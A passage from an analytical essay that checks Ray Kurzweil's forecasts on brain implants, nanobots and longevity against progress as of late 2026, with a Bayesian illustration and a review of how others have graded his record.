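Electrodes also have to keep working. After the threads in Neuralink's first participant pulled back from the brain, Musk estimated that only 10% to 15% of the implant was working. Tesla Mag reports that later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. The BrainGate trials have accumulated more than 12,000 days of implant data, or about 33 years in total across all participants. A healthy 25-year-old might want a single implant to last longer than that, and would have to choose between keeping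 an ageing device and having another operation.

### Whether a healthy person would want one

Every BCI trial described so far is for patients. Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement only after it has shown consistent safety in patients, according to Contrary Research. Neuralink's work on sight is at an even earlier stage, and its *Clinical Trials* page still describes the vision trial as upcoming.

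Regulators will probably be much stricter about implants for enhancement than about implants for treatment. They can accept serious complications in half the patients when the alternative is lifelong blindness, but it is hard to imagine them accepting a similar risk for a healthy person who wants faster access to information.

The benefit to healthy people is also doubtful. The best speech implant produces speech at about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation, and the best cursor control is about as good as a mouse, so a healthy person would be having brain surgery to gain abilities they already have. Even a much faster implant might not help if the slow part is deciding what to say, as it often is when people write.

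Kurzweil envisions implants that do more than speed up typing. Many people might accept an operation if an implant could supply a forgotten name as effortlessly as memory does, or let them hold a whole contract in mind at once. But such an implant would have to read and write detailed information in the parts of the brain that handle memory and reasoning. Most human results so far come from areas that control movement. Researchers can label neural activity there by asking someone to attempt a known action, but they can't label a half-formed thought in the same way.

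### Whether AI will speed things up

AI has already improved decoding a good deal. Card and colleagues switched to a transformer without changing the electrodes, and the decoder then needed little or no daily calibration. Neuralink trained a network on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings and says its decoders then worked for weeks without recalibration. In *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, Chu credits advances in AI with helping to turn BCIs from a theoretical idea into a potential treatment. If software keeps getting more out of each electrode, the slow growth in channels matters less than the table suggests.

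AI might remove the need for surgery. Meta trained a system called Brain2Qwerty v2 to decode typed sentences from brain activity, using about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers. Each volunteer typed for ten hours while a magnetoencephalography (MEG) device measured the brain's faint magnetic fields from outside the head. This could eventually help people who cannot speak, but MEG normally needs bulky equipment in a shielded room, and the volunteers were physically typing on keyboards. The method also cannot send signals into the brain.

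Some of the improvement in decoding comes from language models, which fill gaps with what people usually say. That helps with a message to a relative but should help much less with thoughts that nobody has ever written down. AI may also help engineers design better electrodes and surgical robots, and human-level AI by 2029 could make progress much faster in the years that follow. But testing whether an implant stays safe for many years would still be slow because, as with treatments for ageing, researchers have to wait years for the results.

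Kurzweil's current dates leave little time for this. In April 2026 he said that brains and AI would merge in the early 2030s, making it hard for people to tell where a thought came from, as 이 reported. He doesn't expect AI to enter the brain without surgery until the mid to late 2030s, so the first people to merge with AI would presumably need an operation within about six years, before anyone has tested such an implant in healthy volunteers. His older idea of sending nanobots through the bloodstream would avoid surgery, but it depends on technology even less developed than electrodes.

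Kurzweil could also claim success on a looser reading of his forecasts, because someone who consults an AI all day through a phone or glasses may already be unsure which ideas were their own. But that would not require any connection to the brain.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Implants restore hearing | About a million cochlear implants by 2022 | Met, and largely true already in 1999 |
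| Cochlear implants are everywhere by 2029 | Still for people with hearing loss | Far off |
| People wear displays in their eyes by 2029 | An approved implant restores coarse central vision to some blind people | Partly met for patients; far off as an everyday display |
| High-bandwidth brain connections are perfected by 2029 | Good results in small trials | Partly met; wider medical use possible by 2029, perfection far off |
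| Implants for memory and reasoning are available by 2029 | No trial in healthy people among the programmes above | Far off |
| Simple BCIs affect daily life as smartphones do by about 2034 | Patients only | Far off |
| Brains and AI merge in the early 2030s | Links carry about as much as a mouse or slow speech | Far off, unless a phone counts |

Even the medical successes will probably involve few people in 2029. If Neuralink doubled its participants every year from about 30 in November 2026, it would have about 240 in November 2029. Approval could speed up this growth considerably, but each new user would still need a surgeon, an operating theatre and someone to pay for the procedure.

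## The forecasts about nanotechnology and long life

Kurzweil proposed sending nanobots into the brain through the bloodstream as an alternative to surgery. *The Singularity Is Near* argues that surgeons can put an implant in only a few places, whereas nanobots could occupy billions of positions throughout the brain and leave on command. Kurzweil expected similar machines to keep the rest of the body young, so his forecasts about long life depend partly on nanotechnology.

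### Machines that place molecules

People now use "nanotechnology" for almost anything with working parts smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). By that definition it arrived long ago. Transistors are that small, and the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 travel in fatty particles of roughly that size. Kurzweil meant the far more ambitious technology that the engineer Eric Drexler described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

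Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a machine that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in the right place. In Kurzweil's summary, a tiny robot arm works in a near-vacuum, and its tip removes single hydrogen atoms from a surface or deposits carbon where the design requires it. One arm would make almost nothing in a human lifetime, so a central computer would broadcast the same instructions to trillions of arms. Kurzweil imagined a tabletop unit that could make copies of itself and turn out computers, clothes or cooked meals for pennies a pound.

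Such a factory could also make nanobots. Kurzweil cited designs by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, including an artificial red blood cell that would let a runner sprint for 15 minutes without taking a breath. Other nanobots would destroy pathogens or correct errors in DNA. Nanobots in the brain's capillaries would detect when nearby neurons fired, and make them fire or stop them from firing. They could put a person inside a virtual world by replacing the signals from the senses. Kurzweil thought this would be feasible within about 25 years, or by around 2030.

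### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, took up nanotechnology after reading Drexler's book but came to think that assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) contains that letter and the three that followed.

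Drexler said that his assemblers had no such fingers. Living cells do precise chemistry without them, using enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins). Smalley accepted this but asked where a nanobot would get its enzymes and how they would work without water. He wrote that chemistry in water can produce wood and flesh, but not steel or a silicon crystal.

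Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and mechanical arms, not enzymes or swarms of self-copying robots. The conveyors would carry molecules to the arms, which would bring them together at the right angle. This would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules involved apart. He calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer.

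Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but seldom the one you want. During a reaction, many atoms have to move along a particular path. Guiding them takes a large, precisely shaped group of other atoms, which is roughly what an enzyme is. He expected the list of reactions that work without one to be "very, very short."

The main question is therefore how many useful reactions an arm can control by position alone. Drexler had calculations and computer models, but no working machine to show Smalley.

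In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler the day the letters came out. He argued that Smalley had attacked a design nobody proposed, that chemists had known for about 20 years that some enzymes work without water, and that life proves molecular assembly is possible. He also accused Smalley of reasoning that whatever does not exist today can never exist. He reused much of the essay in his 2005 book.

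Kurzweil was right about the fingers and the enzymes. But living cells show only that assembly works with enzymes, which Smalley had already granted, and Smalley did give a reason for his doubts besides the absence of a working assembler. Even if Drexler had been right on every point, that would not have shown when an assembler would be built. Kurzweil admitted that nobody had fully specified one, yet he wrote that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease. Drexler himself said that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve molecular assembly, and he called for a large engineering programme. With three years of the decade left, nobody has built an assembler.

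### What researchers have built

Several research groups have made tiny devices that do part of what a nanobot would have to do.

| Device | Size | Power and movement | Control | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA tube (Beijing and Arizona, 2018) | About 90 nanometres long | No power source; drifts with the blood | Opens when it meets a protein found on tumour blood vessels | Mice, with safety tests in miniature pigs |
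| Magnetic capsule (ETH Zurich, 2025) | Up to about 2 millimetres | Magnets outside the body | An operator steers it while watching X-ray images | Model blood vessels, pigs and a sheep |
| Robot with a computer (Pennsylvania and Michigan, 2025) | About 200 × 300 × 50 micrometres | About 75 billionths of a watt from light; pushes itself with an electric field | Its own program, which light pulses load | Liquid in a laboratory |

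The DNA device is the only one of the three small enough for a capillary. Researchers folded a sheet of DNA into a tube with a clotting enzyme inside. When the tube opened in a tumour, the enzyme blocked the tumour's blood supply, and mice with melanoma survived about twice as long. The device is an ingenious drug, but "robot" is a generous name for it, because all it does is open once, and nobody can send it new instructions.

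The Zurich capsule is the closest to being used in patients. A doctor would release it from a catheter, steer it to a clot or tumour, and heat it with a rapidly changing magnetic field so that it dissolves and releases a drug. It has no computer because the doctor makes all the decisions, which probably makes it easier to get approved.

The robots from Pennsylvania and Michigan fit the ordinary meaning of "robot" best. They measure temperature, follow a program and report their readings by wiggling in a pattern that a camera can record through a microscope. This is remarkable at that size, but the light and the microscope they rely on would be useless deep inside a body.

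### From a speck to a blood cell

Capillaries are about 5 to 10 micrometres wide, so a robot 200 micrometres across is 20 to 40 times as wide as a capillary. Red blood cells bend to get through the narrowest capillaries, which a rigid chip cannot do.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of four in each dimension per decade. At that rate, the 200-micrometre robot of 2025 would shrink to the width of a capillary between about 2047 and 2052. A new design might reach that size sooner, but smaller robots have less power. If engineers made the 2025 robot 40 times smaller in every dimension, its solar cells would have 1/1,600 of the area and produce about 50 trillionths of a watt, even in bright light.

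A nanobot could burn glucose from the blood instead. Freitas and the physicist Tad Hogg studied this in 2010 and calculated that a robot about a micrometre across could get a few tens of trillionths of a watt, roughly the same amount. That might be enough for simple sensing. It is hopeless for the onboard computers Kurzweil forecast in 1999, which were to match a human brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 50 trillionths of a watt allows:

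(5 × 10⁻¹¹) ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ erasures per second

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is about a million times higher. He expected engineers to get round this limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, but no practical computer works that way yet.

Propulsion is also difficult. The laboratory robots swim about one body length per second in still liquid, and blood in a capillary moves faster. The chemist George Whitesides objected that water molecules would jostle a nanoscale submarine off course. Kurzweil replied that medical nanobots would be at least 10,000 times larger than a water molecule, which seems a fair answer for robots the size of blood cells. The reply does not explain how the robots would stay near a chosen neuron, or how billions of them would exchange signals with a computer outside the skull.

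The number of robots is also a problem. A billion robots of the Pennsylvania and Michigan design would take up three litres, more than half the volume of an adult's blood. A billion the size of red blood cells would fit in a tenth of a millilitre, but somebody would have to manufacture them. Kurzweil thought this would require self-copying at some level, and he acknowledged the danger that the copying could get out of control. The robots would also have to leave the body. The kidneys filter out only particles a few nanometres wide, and immune cells in the liver and spleen tend to swallow larger ones. Kurzweil wrote of directing the robots to leave, but that would require all of them to still be working.

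In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that successful animal experiments had already used the concept of blood-borne nanobots. One of his examples, a capsule that protected insulin-producing cells and cured diabetes in rats, was an implant with seven-nanometre pores, not a robot. He also described a drug-releasing chip for use under the skin that might reach the market by 2008. The chip was far simpler than a nanobot, but researchers didn't publish its first trial in people, which involved eight women, until 2012.

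### Life expectancy

Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019 and reach 120 in 2029, according to Coast to Coast AM's *Human Life Expectancy*. Even in Japan, life expectancy was only about 84 in 2019.

Kurzweil forecast a life expectancy of 120 years by 2029. The United Nations put world life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024. In the United States it was 79.0 that year, up from 76.7 in 1999, and it would have to rise by 41 years in five to meet the forecast. The average person would then live almost as long as Jeanne Calment, who had the longest documented human life and died in 1997 aged 122. Unless the death rate collapses within three years, the forecast will be wrong by about four decades.

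Single breakthroughs would not close a gap like that. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer deaths would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most people saved would soon die of something else. Kurzweil would agree that curing diseases one at a time is not enough, which is why he wants to treat ageing itself.

### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil now talks less about life expectancy at birth than about longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life for every year that passes. 이 recalls a 2016 interview in which Kurzweil expected this from 2029 and thought nanobots would make it possible by taking over from the immune system. An extract from his 2024 book, published in Fortune, gives the date as "around 2030" for the most diligent and informed people. He now expects drugs and nutrition discovered with the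 help of AI to keep them alive until nanobots arrive. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, gives a range from 2029 to 2035. In 2026 he said 2032.

A three-year delay over ten years is not terrible for a forecast of this kind. Some of his earlier forecasts were less accurate. In 2009, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. In 2005 he wrote that within 10 to 20 years biotechnology would provide far more powerful ways to stop, and in many cases reverse, each disease and ageing process. Medicine has improved since then, but nobody can reverse ageing in people.

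World life expectancy rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, about three and a half months a year, so Kurzweil's claim that medicine already gives back four months a year is roughly right for the world. But much of that gain came from saving children and treating infections in poorer countries. Americans aged 65 could expect to live another 17.7 years in 1999 and 19.7 in 2024, a gain of about one month a year. For the people who most want to escape ageing, progress has been much slower than Kurzweil suggests, unless people who are diligent about their health are doing far better than average.

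He also describes escape velocity as the point where a person's risk of dying stops rising with age. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. To keep it level, medicine would have to cut the death rate at each age by about 8% a year (1 − 2^(−1/8)), or 58% in a decade. In rich countries, death rates among older people have typically fallen by 1% or 2% a year.

In the SELECT trial, semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, cut deaths among overweight people with heart disease by about 19% over roughly three years. That is one of the better results in recent medicine, and it equals about two and a half years of the decline in death rates that escape velocity requires. Reaching escape velocity would take a new drug that good every two and a half years, each adding to the benefits of the last and working for nearly everybody.

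A large rise in life expectancy in a single year would not be enough evidence for Kurzweil's claim. American life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022, mainly because fewer people died of Covid-19. Kurzweil also limits his claim to diligent people, who tend to be healthier and richer anyway, so official statistics may not settle it in 2032 either.

Few researchers on ageing share Kurzweil's date. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies the limits of human lifespan, thinks radical life extension is implausible this century. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, he and his colleagues reported that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. Even the optimists give later dates. According to *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026), the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey gives about even odds by the middle or late 2030s, and the geneticist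 George Church has suggested 2050. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) notes that most longevity research is still in cells, animals or early human trials, and often aims at one disease.

### How much time AI could save

Kurzweil's best argument is that medicine is turning into an information technology. He points out in an extract from his 2024 book (Freethink, *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*) that the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $50 million in 2003 to as little as $399 in early 2023. In this 125,000-fold drop, the cost halved about every 14 months, close to the pace he forecast for computing. Yet American life expectancy rose by only about a year over the same period, partly because of the pandemic. Cheaper sequencing has been very useful to researchers, but its cost was evidently not what kept most people from living longer.

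AI may remove more of the obstacles than cheap sequencing did. It can search millions of possible drugs and suggest which biological processes to target. It could also find new uses for approved drugs, which would save years because doctors already know a good deal about their safety. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it may produce new ideas about ageing.

Testing those ideas is the slow part. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to approval, with about half of that spent on trials in people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, after an exceptionally fast trial. The trial could move that fast only because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could compare infection rates within months. Trials of treatments for ageing take much longer. TAME, a proposed trial of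 the diabetes drug metformin, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. If a trial like that began in January 2027, it would end in 2033, a year after Kurzweil's date.

Kurzweil hopes to avoid the wait by using biological simulators, which he says would produce safety and effectiveness data "in hours rather than the years" that trials need (quoted by Hopewell). But regulators would want evidence that a simulator's predictions about ageing are right, and the obvious way to check is to treat people and follow them for many years. A reliable blood test for the rate of ageing would help more, because researchers could measure a drug's effect after a year or two. Several groups are developing such tests, but nobody has shown that lowering a person's score makes them live longer.

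AI could plausibly speed up the discovery of treatments by 2029 and still have little effect on death rates by 2032. A large effect in the late 2030s is easier to imagine.

### Which dates have passed and which have not

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy above 100 | 2019 | Missed |
| Rejuvenation to a biological age of 40 | 2024 | Missed |
| Biotechnology can stop, and often reverse, each ageing process | 2015 to 2025 | Missed |
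| Molecular assembly helps to overcome poverty and disease | 2020s | Almost certain to miss |
| Life expectancy around 120 | 2029 | Almost certain to miss |
| Microscopic robots with a brain's computing power | 2029 | Almost certain to miss |
| Longevity escape velocity | 2029, later 2032 | Very likely to miss 2029; 2032 is open but unlikely |
| Nanobots link brains to computers through the capillaries | About 2030, later the 2030s | Open, but with no working prototype |
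| Medicine largely overcomes disease and ageing | End of the 2030s | Open |

Business Standard's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book also places the brain nanobots in the 2030s, so the forecast can't be counted as a failure now, or even in 2029. But Kurzweil expected nanobots to be built using molecular assembly developed in the 2020s, so a delay in that technology makes the 2030s date less likely too. He could still be right if AI leads to another way to build them, but engineers would then have to go from no prototype to billions of safe robots in people's brains in about 13 years.

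## How far the AI forecasts should raise trust in the method

If a computer passes the Turing test under the bet's rules in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date that made him famous. That would be a reason to take his other dates more seriously, though a weaker one the more likely he was to get this date right by luck.

In the calculation below, Kurzweil's method of extending technological trends counts as reliable if most of the dates it gives are right to within a few years.

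### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. In its simplest form, which uses odds, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The numbers here are illustrations, and readers can substitute their own.

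Suppose the odds that the method is reliable start at 1:4, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that success on AI has a probability of 0.6 if the method is reliable and 0.2 if it isn't. A success then gives:

1/4 × 0.6/0.2 = 3/4

Odds of 3:4 are a probability of 43%, so trust in the method has more than doubled. Now suppose that the forecasts about implants and nanotechnology both miss, and that this has a probability of 0.4 if the method is reliable and 0.9 if it isn't:

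3/4 × 0.4/0.9 = 1/3

Odds of 1:3 are a probability of 25%. The misses cancel most of the gain from the AI forecasts, so trust in the method ends slightly higher than it began. Different inputs can change this result a lot.

| Change to the example | Trust after the AI success | Trust after the misses as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 25% |
| Trust starts at 50% | 75% | 57% |
| Trust starts at 10% | 25% | 13% |
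| An unreliable method succeeds on AI with probability 0.05 | 75% | 57% |
| An unreliable method succeeds on AI with probability 0.4 | 27% | 14% |
| A reliable method misses on the rest with probability 0.8 | 43% | 40% |
| A reliable method misses on the rest with probability 0.1 | 43% | 8% |

People who disagree about Kurzweil mostly disagree about two of these inputs. The first is the chance that his AI forecast would succeed by luck. That estimate should be the one an informed person would have given in 1999, when few people agreed with his date, and should not be raised because many people now expect AI soon. The second is how surprising the misses would be if the method worked. Someone who thinks the method only ever applied to computing will hardly be surprised by them, but Kurzweil cannot easily take that view because he used the same reasoning for medicine and nanotechnology. If the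 0.4 in the example drops to 0.3, the misses exactly cancel the effect of the AI success and trust returns to 20%.

These results can't be final before 2030, because neither the success nor the misses have happened yet. If the AI forecast fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8 and trust falls to 11%. Until the outcome is known, a reasonable estimate is the average of 43% and 11%, weighted by the chance of success. That average is 38% using the 85% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil in the bet, and 28% using Manifold's 54%. So anyone who accepts the example's numbers should already trust the method a little more than in 1999, before counting the likely misses.

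If a computer first passed the Turing test in 2031, Kurzweil would lose his bet, but the result would be almost as good evidence for his method as a pass in 2029, because nobody in 1999 could have made a forecast precise enough to distinguish between those two years.

### His earlier record

The starting figure for trust in Kurzweil's method should reflect how his earlier forecasts turned out. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his own forecasts for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, three as wrong, and another 12 as "essentially correct," which mostly meant that he expected them to come true within a few years. The 86% accuracy rate he still cites combines the entirely and essentially correct forecasts.

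In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, split the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group was much harsher. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reports that Kurzweil did much worse when Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

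The programmer Dan Luu graded even more strictly in a 2022 review of well-known futurists. He judged 4 of 59 Kurzweil forecasts correct, using the Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure.

| Grader | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86%, including "essentially correct" | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42%, including weakly true | 46%, including weakly false |
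| Second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30%, including weakly true | 57%, including weakly false |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24%, including weakly true | 67%, including weakly false |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, for various years | 7% | 93% |

The graders often agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what Kurzweil's words meant. He had forecast that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore music players as pins. A phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, though he is right that a smartphone is a personal computer.

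Luu gives no credit for near misses, and his method is harsh on everyone who makes bold forecasts. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. But Luu's more damaging criticism is that Kurzweil's successful forecasts tended to be safe ones, such as that no economic collapse would stop growth, and that they owed nothing to his ideas about exponential progress.

Luu also objects to how people read Armstrong's percentages, which come from adding up every vote on every statement. When the votes are averaged for each of the 105 statements for 2019, only three statements round to "true" and 32 to "false." Averaging makes Kurzweil look both less right and less wrong because disagreement among volunteers pulls scores toward the middle. Luu's complaint that volunteers skipped statements is fair for the 2009 grading, where each statement got only about three ratings, but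 it matters less for 2019, where 24 of the 34 volunteers rated everything.

It is not unusual for futurists to rate their own forecasts highly. In the blog post *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist judged 66% of his own team's forecasts correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%.

These percentages don't measure how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the same problem with a list of 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate, close to Kurzweil's 42% for 2009, though Kahn and Wiener were forecasting 33 years ahead and Kurzweil about ten. Muehlhauser says it is hard to tell how good 45% is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was. Holden Karnofsky,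 who takes a milder view of futurists than Luu does, concedes on his blog Cold Takes that there is no clear benchmark for telling a fine record from a bad one.

Nobody seems to have a proper baseline for Kurzweil either. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post remembered reading the 1999 book in high school and marking in the margins which forecasts seemed right. If somebody had collected a few hundred such copies, we would know much more about how impressive his successes are.

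Kurzweil's dated forecasts have failed at least as often as they have succeeded on every grading except his own, and the longer-range ones did worse. This record makes a starting figure well below 50% reasonable, but does not support 20% in particular. Using the record to choose the starting figure and then again as new evidence would count it twice.

### Luck, and forecasts that succeed together

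Perhaps someone was bound to be right by chance. If 20 forecasters each independently have a 5% chance of naming the right date by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Journalists would then write about the successful forecaster rather than the other 19.

Suppose you learn only that at least one of 20 forecasters, including Kurzweil, was right. Assuming, as before, that a reliable method would give him a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the 20 is right is 85% if his method is reliable and 64% if it isn't. Learning this should raise trust in his method only from 20% to 25%.

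But this objection works best against people who become known because they succeeded. Kurzweil was well known for his AI forecast by 2002, when he bet money on it, and critics have argued about it by name ever since. Since people had picked him out in advance, what matters is the chance that he would succeed by luck, not the chance that some forecaster would. The same reply answers much of the worry about his hundreds of other forecasts. Choosing the most successful one afterwards would prove little, but he singled out the Turing test when he made the bet, 27 years before the deadline.

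A supporter could also count one success as several. Kurzweil forecast that machines in 2029 would pass the Turing test, produce new science and make popular art, and all three might happen. They would not be independent successes, because one very capable kind of AI would probably do all of them. Three independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise trust in the example from 20% to 87%. These three together should raise it to something much closer to the original 43%.

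The same caution applies to Kurzweil's misses. If nobody can build a molecular assembler, the medical nanobots, the brain nanobots and perhaps the defeat of ageing will all be late for that one reason. Counting these as three separate misses, each as damaging as the one in the example, would unfairly cut trust in the method from 43% to 6%.

Splitting forecasts into separate statements causes a similar problem in the graded records. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, but that most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's exercise counted this as two forecasts. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for one of the two by saying that most local roads would not change.

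### Definitions and dates that can move

A forecast whose meaning can change is poor evidence even when people agree that it came true, because a loose definition makes success more likely whether or not the method is reliable. If the probabilities in the example were 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, a success on AI would raise trust only from 20% to 25%.

Kurzweil has stretched the meaning of words in his forecasts before. In his 2010 review, he defended a forecast that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips, pointing out that makers of image sensors already stacked their circuits. But analysts he cited in the same passage expected chips with the newer stacking technique to make up 6% of the market by 2015.

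Kurzweil's AI forecast is much less open to lenient grading, because the bet has written rules and he rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, even though accepting it would have been good publicity. A pass under those rules should therefore count at the full likelihood ratio, and much more than a looser claim in 2029 that AI is "basically" at human level, as judged by Kurzweil's friends.

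Futurists may also choose dates they will live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates tended to fall around their seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly later called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law and described it as a tendency to place a favourable prediction at the latest date still within one's lifetime.

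The evidence for the law was anecdotal, and better data did not support it. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI and tested the law on the 95 they could use. Many of the predicted dates fell well before or well after the end of the predictor's expected life. Their paper contained a spreadsheet error, which Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, but the error affected a different finding, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions.

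Kurzweil's own dates fit the law only in part. He turned 78 in February 2026, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. An American man of his age can expect to live roughly nine more years, so he would probably need medical advances to see 2045. In March 2026, RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that ageing would be solved in the next five to ten years.

Kurzweil has also pushed back his longevity date. Luu quotes a 2001 essay in which Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, which pointed to about 2011. By 2025 he was saying 2032, so the date had moved 21 years in 24. Luu describes it as slipping by more than a year per year. That was true up to 2016, but the date has slipped much more slowly since.

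Kurzweil has not changed his AI date, which counts in his favour. Few researchers shared it when he published it, so a success would be less likely to be luck and therefore more informative. His bet also showed that he was willing to lose $10,000 and be publicly wrong.

Kurzweil's consistency shows that he didn't cheat by changing the AI date, but it doesn't show that he had a good reason to choose it. Luu criticises him for keeping the same method after most of its earlier results had failed, whereas people with better records tend to study their mistakes.

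### The forecaster or the trend

Other people used computing trends to forecast AI, and some got similar dates. One was Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. The blogger Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

Legg also expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020. No supercomputer passed that speed on the standard benchmark until 2022. Like Kurzweil, he was too optimistic about hardware, but his AI date still looks plausible.

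Legg's forecast gives Kurzweil's only limited support because Legg did not reach it independently. In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he says he formed his view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the idea that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades.

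He then added his own argument that more computing and data would make it more valuable to find algorithms that could use them, so people would search harder. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable. If the search succeeded, it should become possible sometime in the 2020s to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which he expected to lead to human-level AI.

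This describes how LLMs came about better than Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain does. It also doesn't require knowing how many calculations the brain performs, although a lifetime of human experience is a fairly rough target too. Legg used Kurzweil's trends without his account of the software and got a very similar date, which suggests that the trends deserve more credit than the rest of the argument.

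Moravec's case is different because he published his own, much lower estimate of the brain's speed the year before Kurzweil's book came out, so he was not copying Kurzweil. But both men were extending the same history of computer prices. The forecasts by Legg, Kurzweil and Moravec are closer to three slightly different readings of one trend than to three independent tests, and their dates range from about 2025 to 2040.

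Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore be good evidence that forecasters could use computing trends to predict its arrival to within roughly a couple of decades, even when few experts expected it so soon. It would be much weaker evidence that anyone could have calculated the year. Kurzweil would deserve credit for seeing the importance of the trend early and for persuading people like Legg, but Moravec would deserve much of the credit too.

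Kurzweil may have helped bring his forecast about, since one of his readers, Shane Legg, co-founded DeepMind, a leading AI company. If so, the forecast's success would be slightly weaker evidence for any law of technological progress. The effect is probably small. Legg thinks DeepMind may have sped up AI progress a bit, but that much of the same work would have happened before long anyway.

Legg was also more open about uncertainty. He gave a 50% chance by 2028 and said he would not be surprised if it took longer. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he has since distinguished two levels of AI. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would follow three to six years later, covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Kurzweil's definition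 is closer to full AGI, which would arrive between 2031 and 2034 on Legg's schedule.

### Trust by domain

A single score for the method hides how much its results differ between fields. In the example, the AI success and the misses in other fields together moved the original 20% to 25%, which is too low for AI and too high for implants and nanotechnology. Scored separately, AI would rise to 43%, while implants and nanotechnology would fall to 10%.

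Kurzweil used similar reasoning in each forecast, so a success in one should raise trust in the others somewhat. But in his 2010 review he wrote that the law of accelerating returns does not apply to technologies that don't process information. His example was razors, which had gone from one blade to two to four, and he mocked the idea that eight-blade razors should come next.

Kurzweil argued that medical progress had been linear because it depended on accidental discoveries, but that medicine had become an information technology since the human genome was decoded. The AI forecasts support this step of his argument least, and the small effect of cheap DNA sequencing on life expectancy counts against it.

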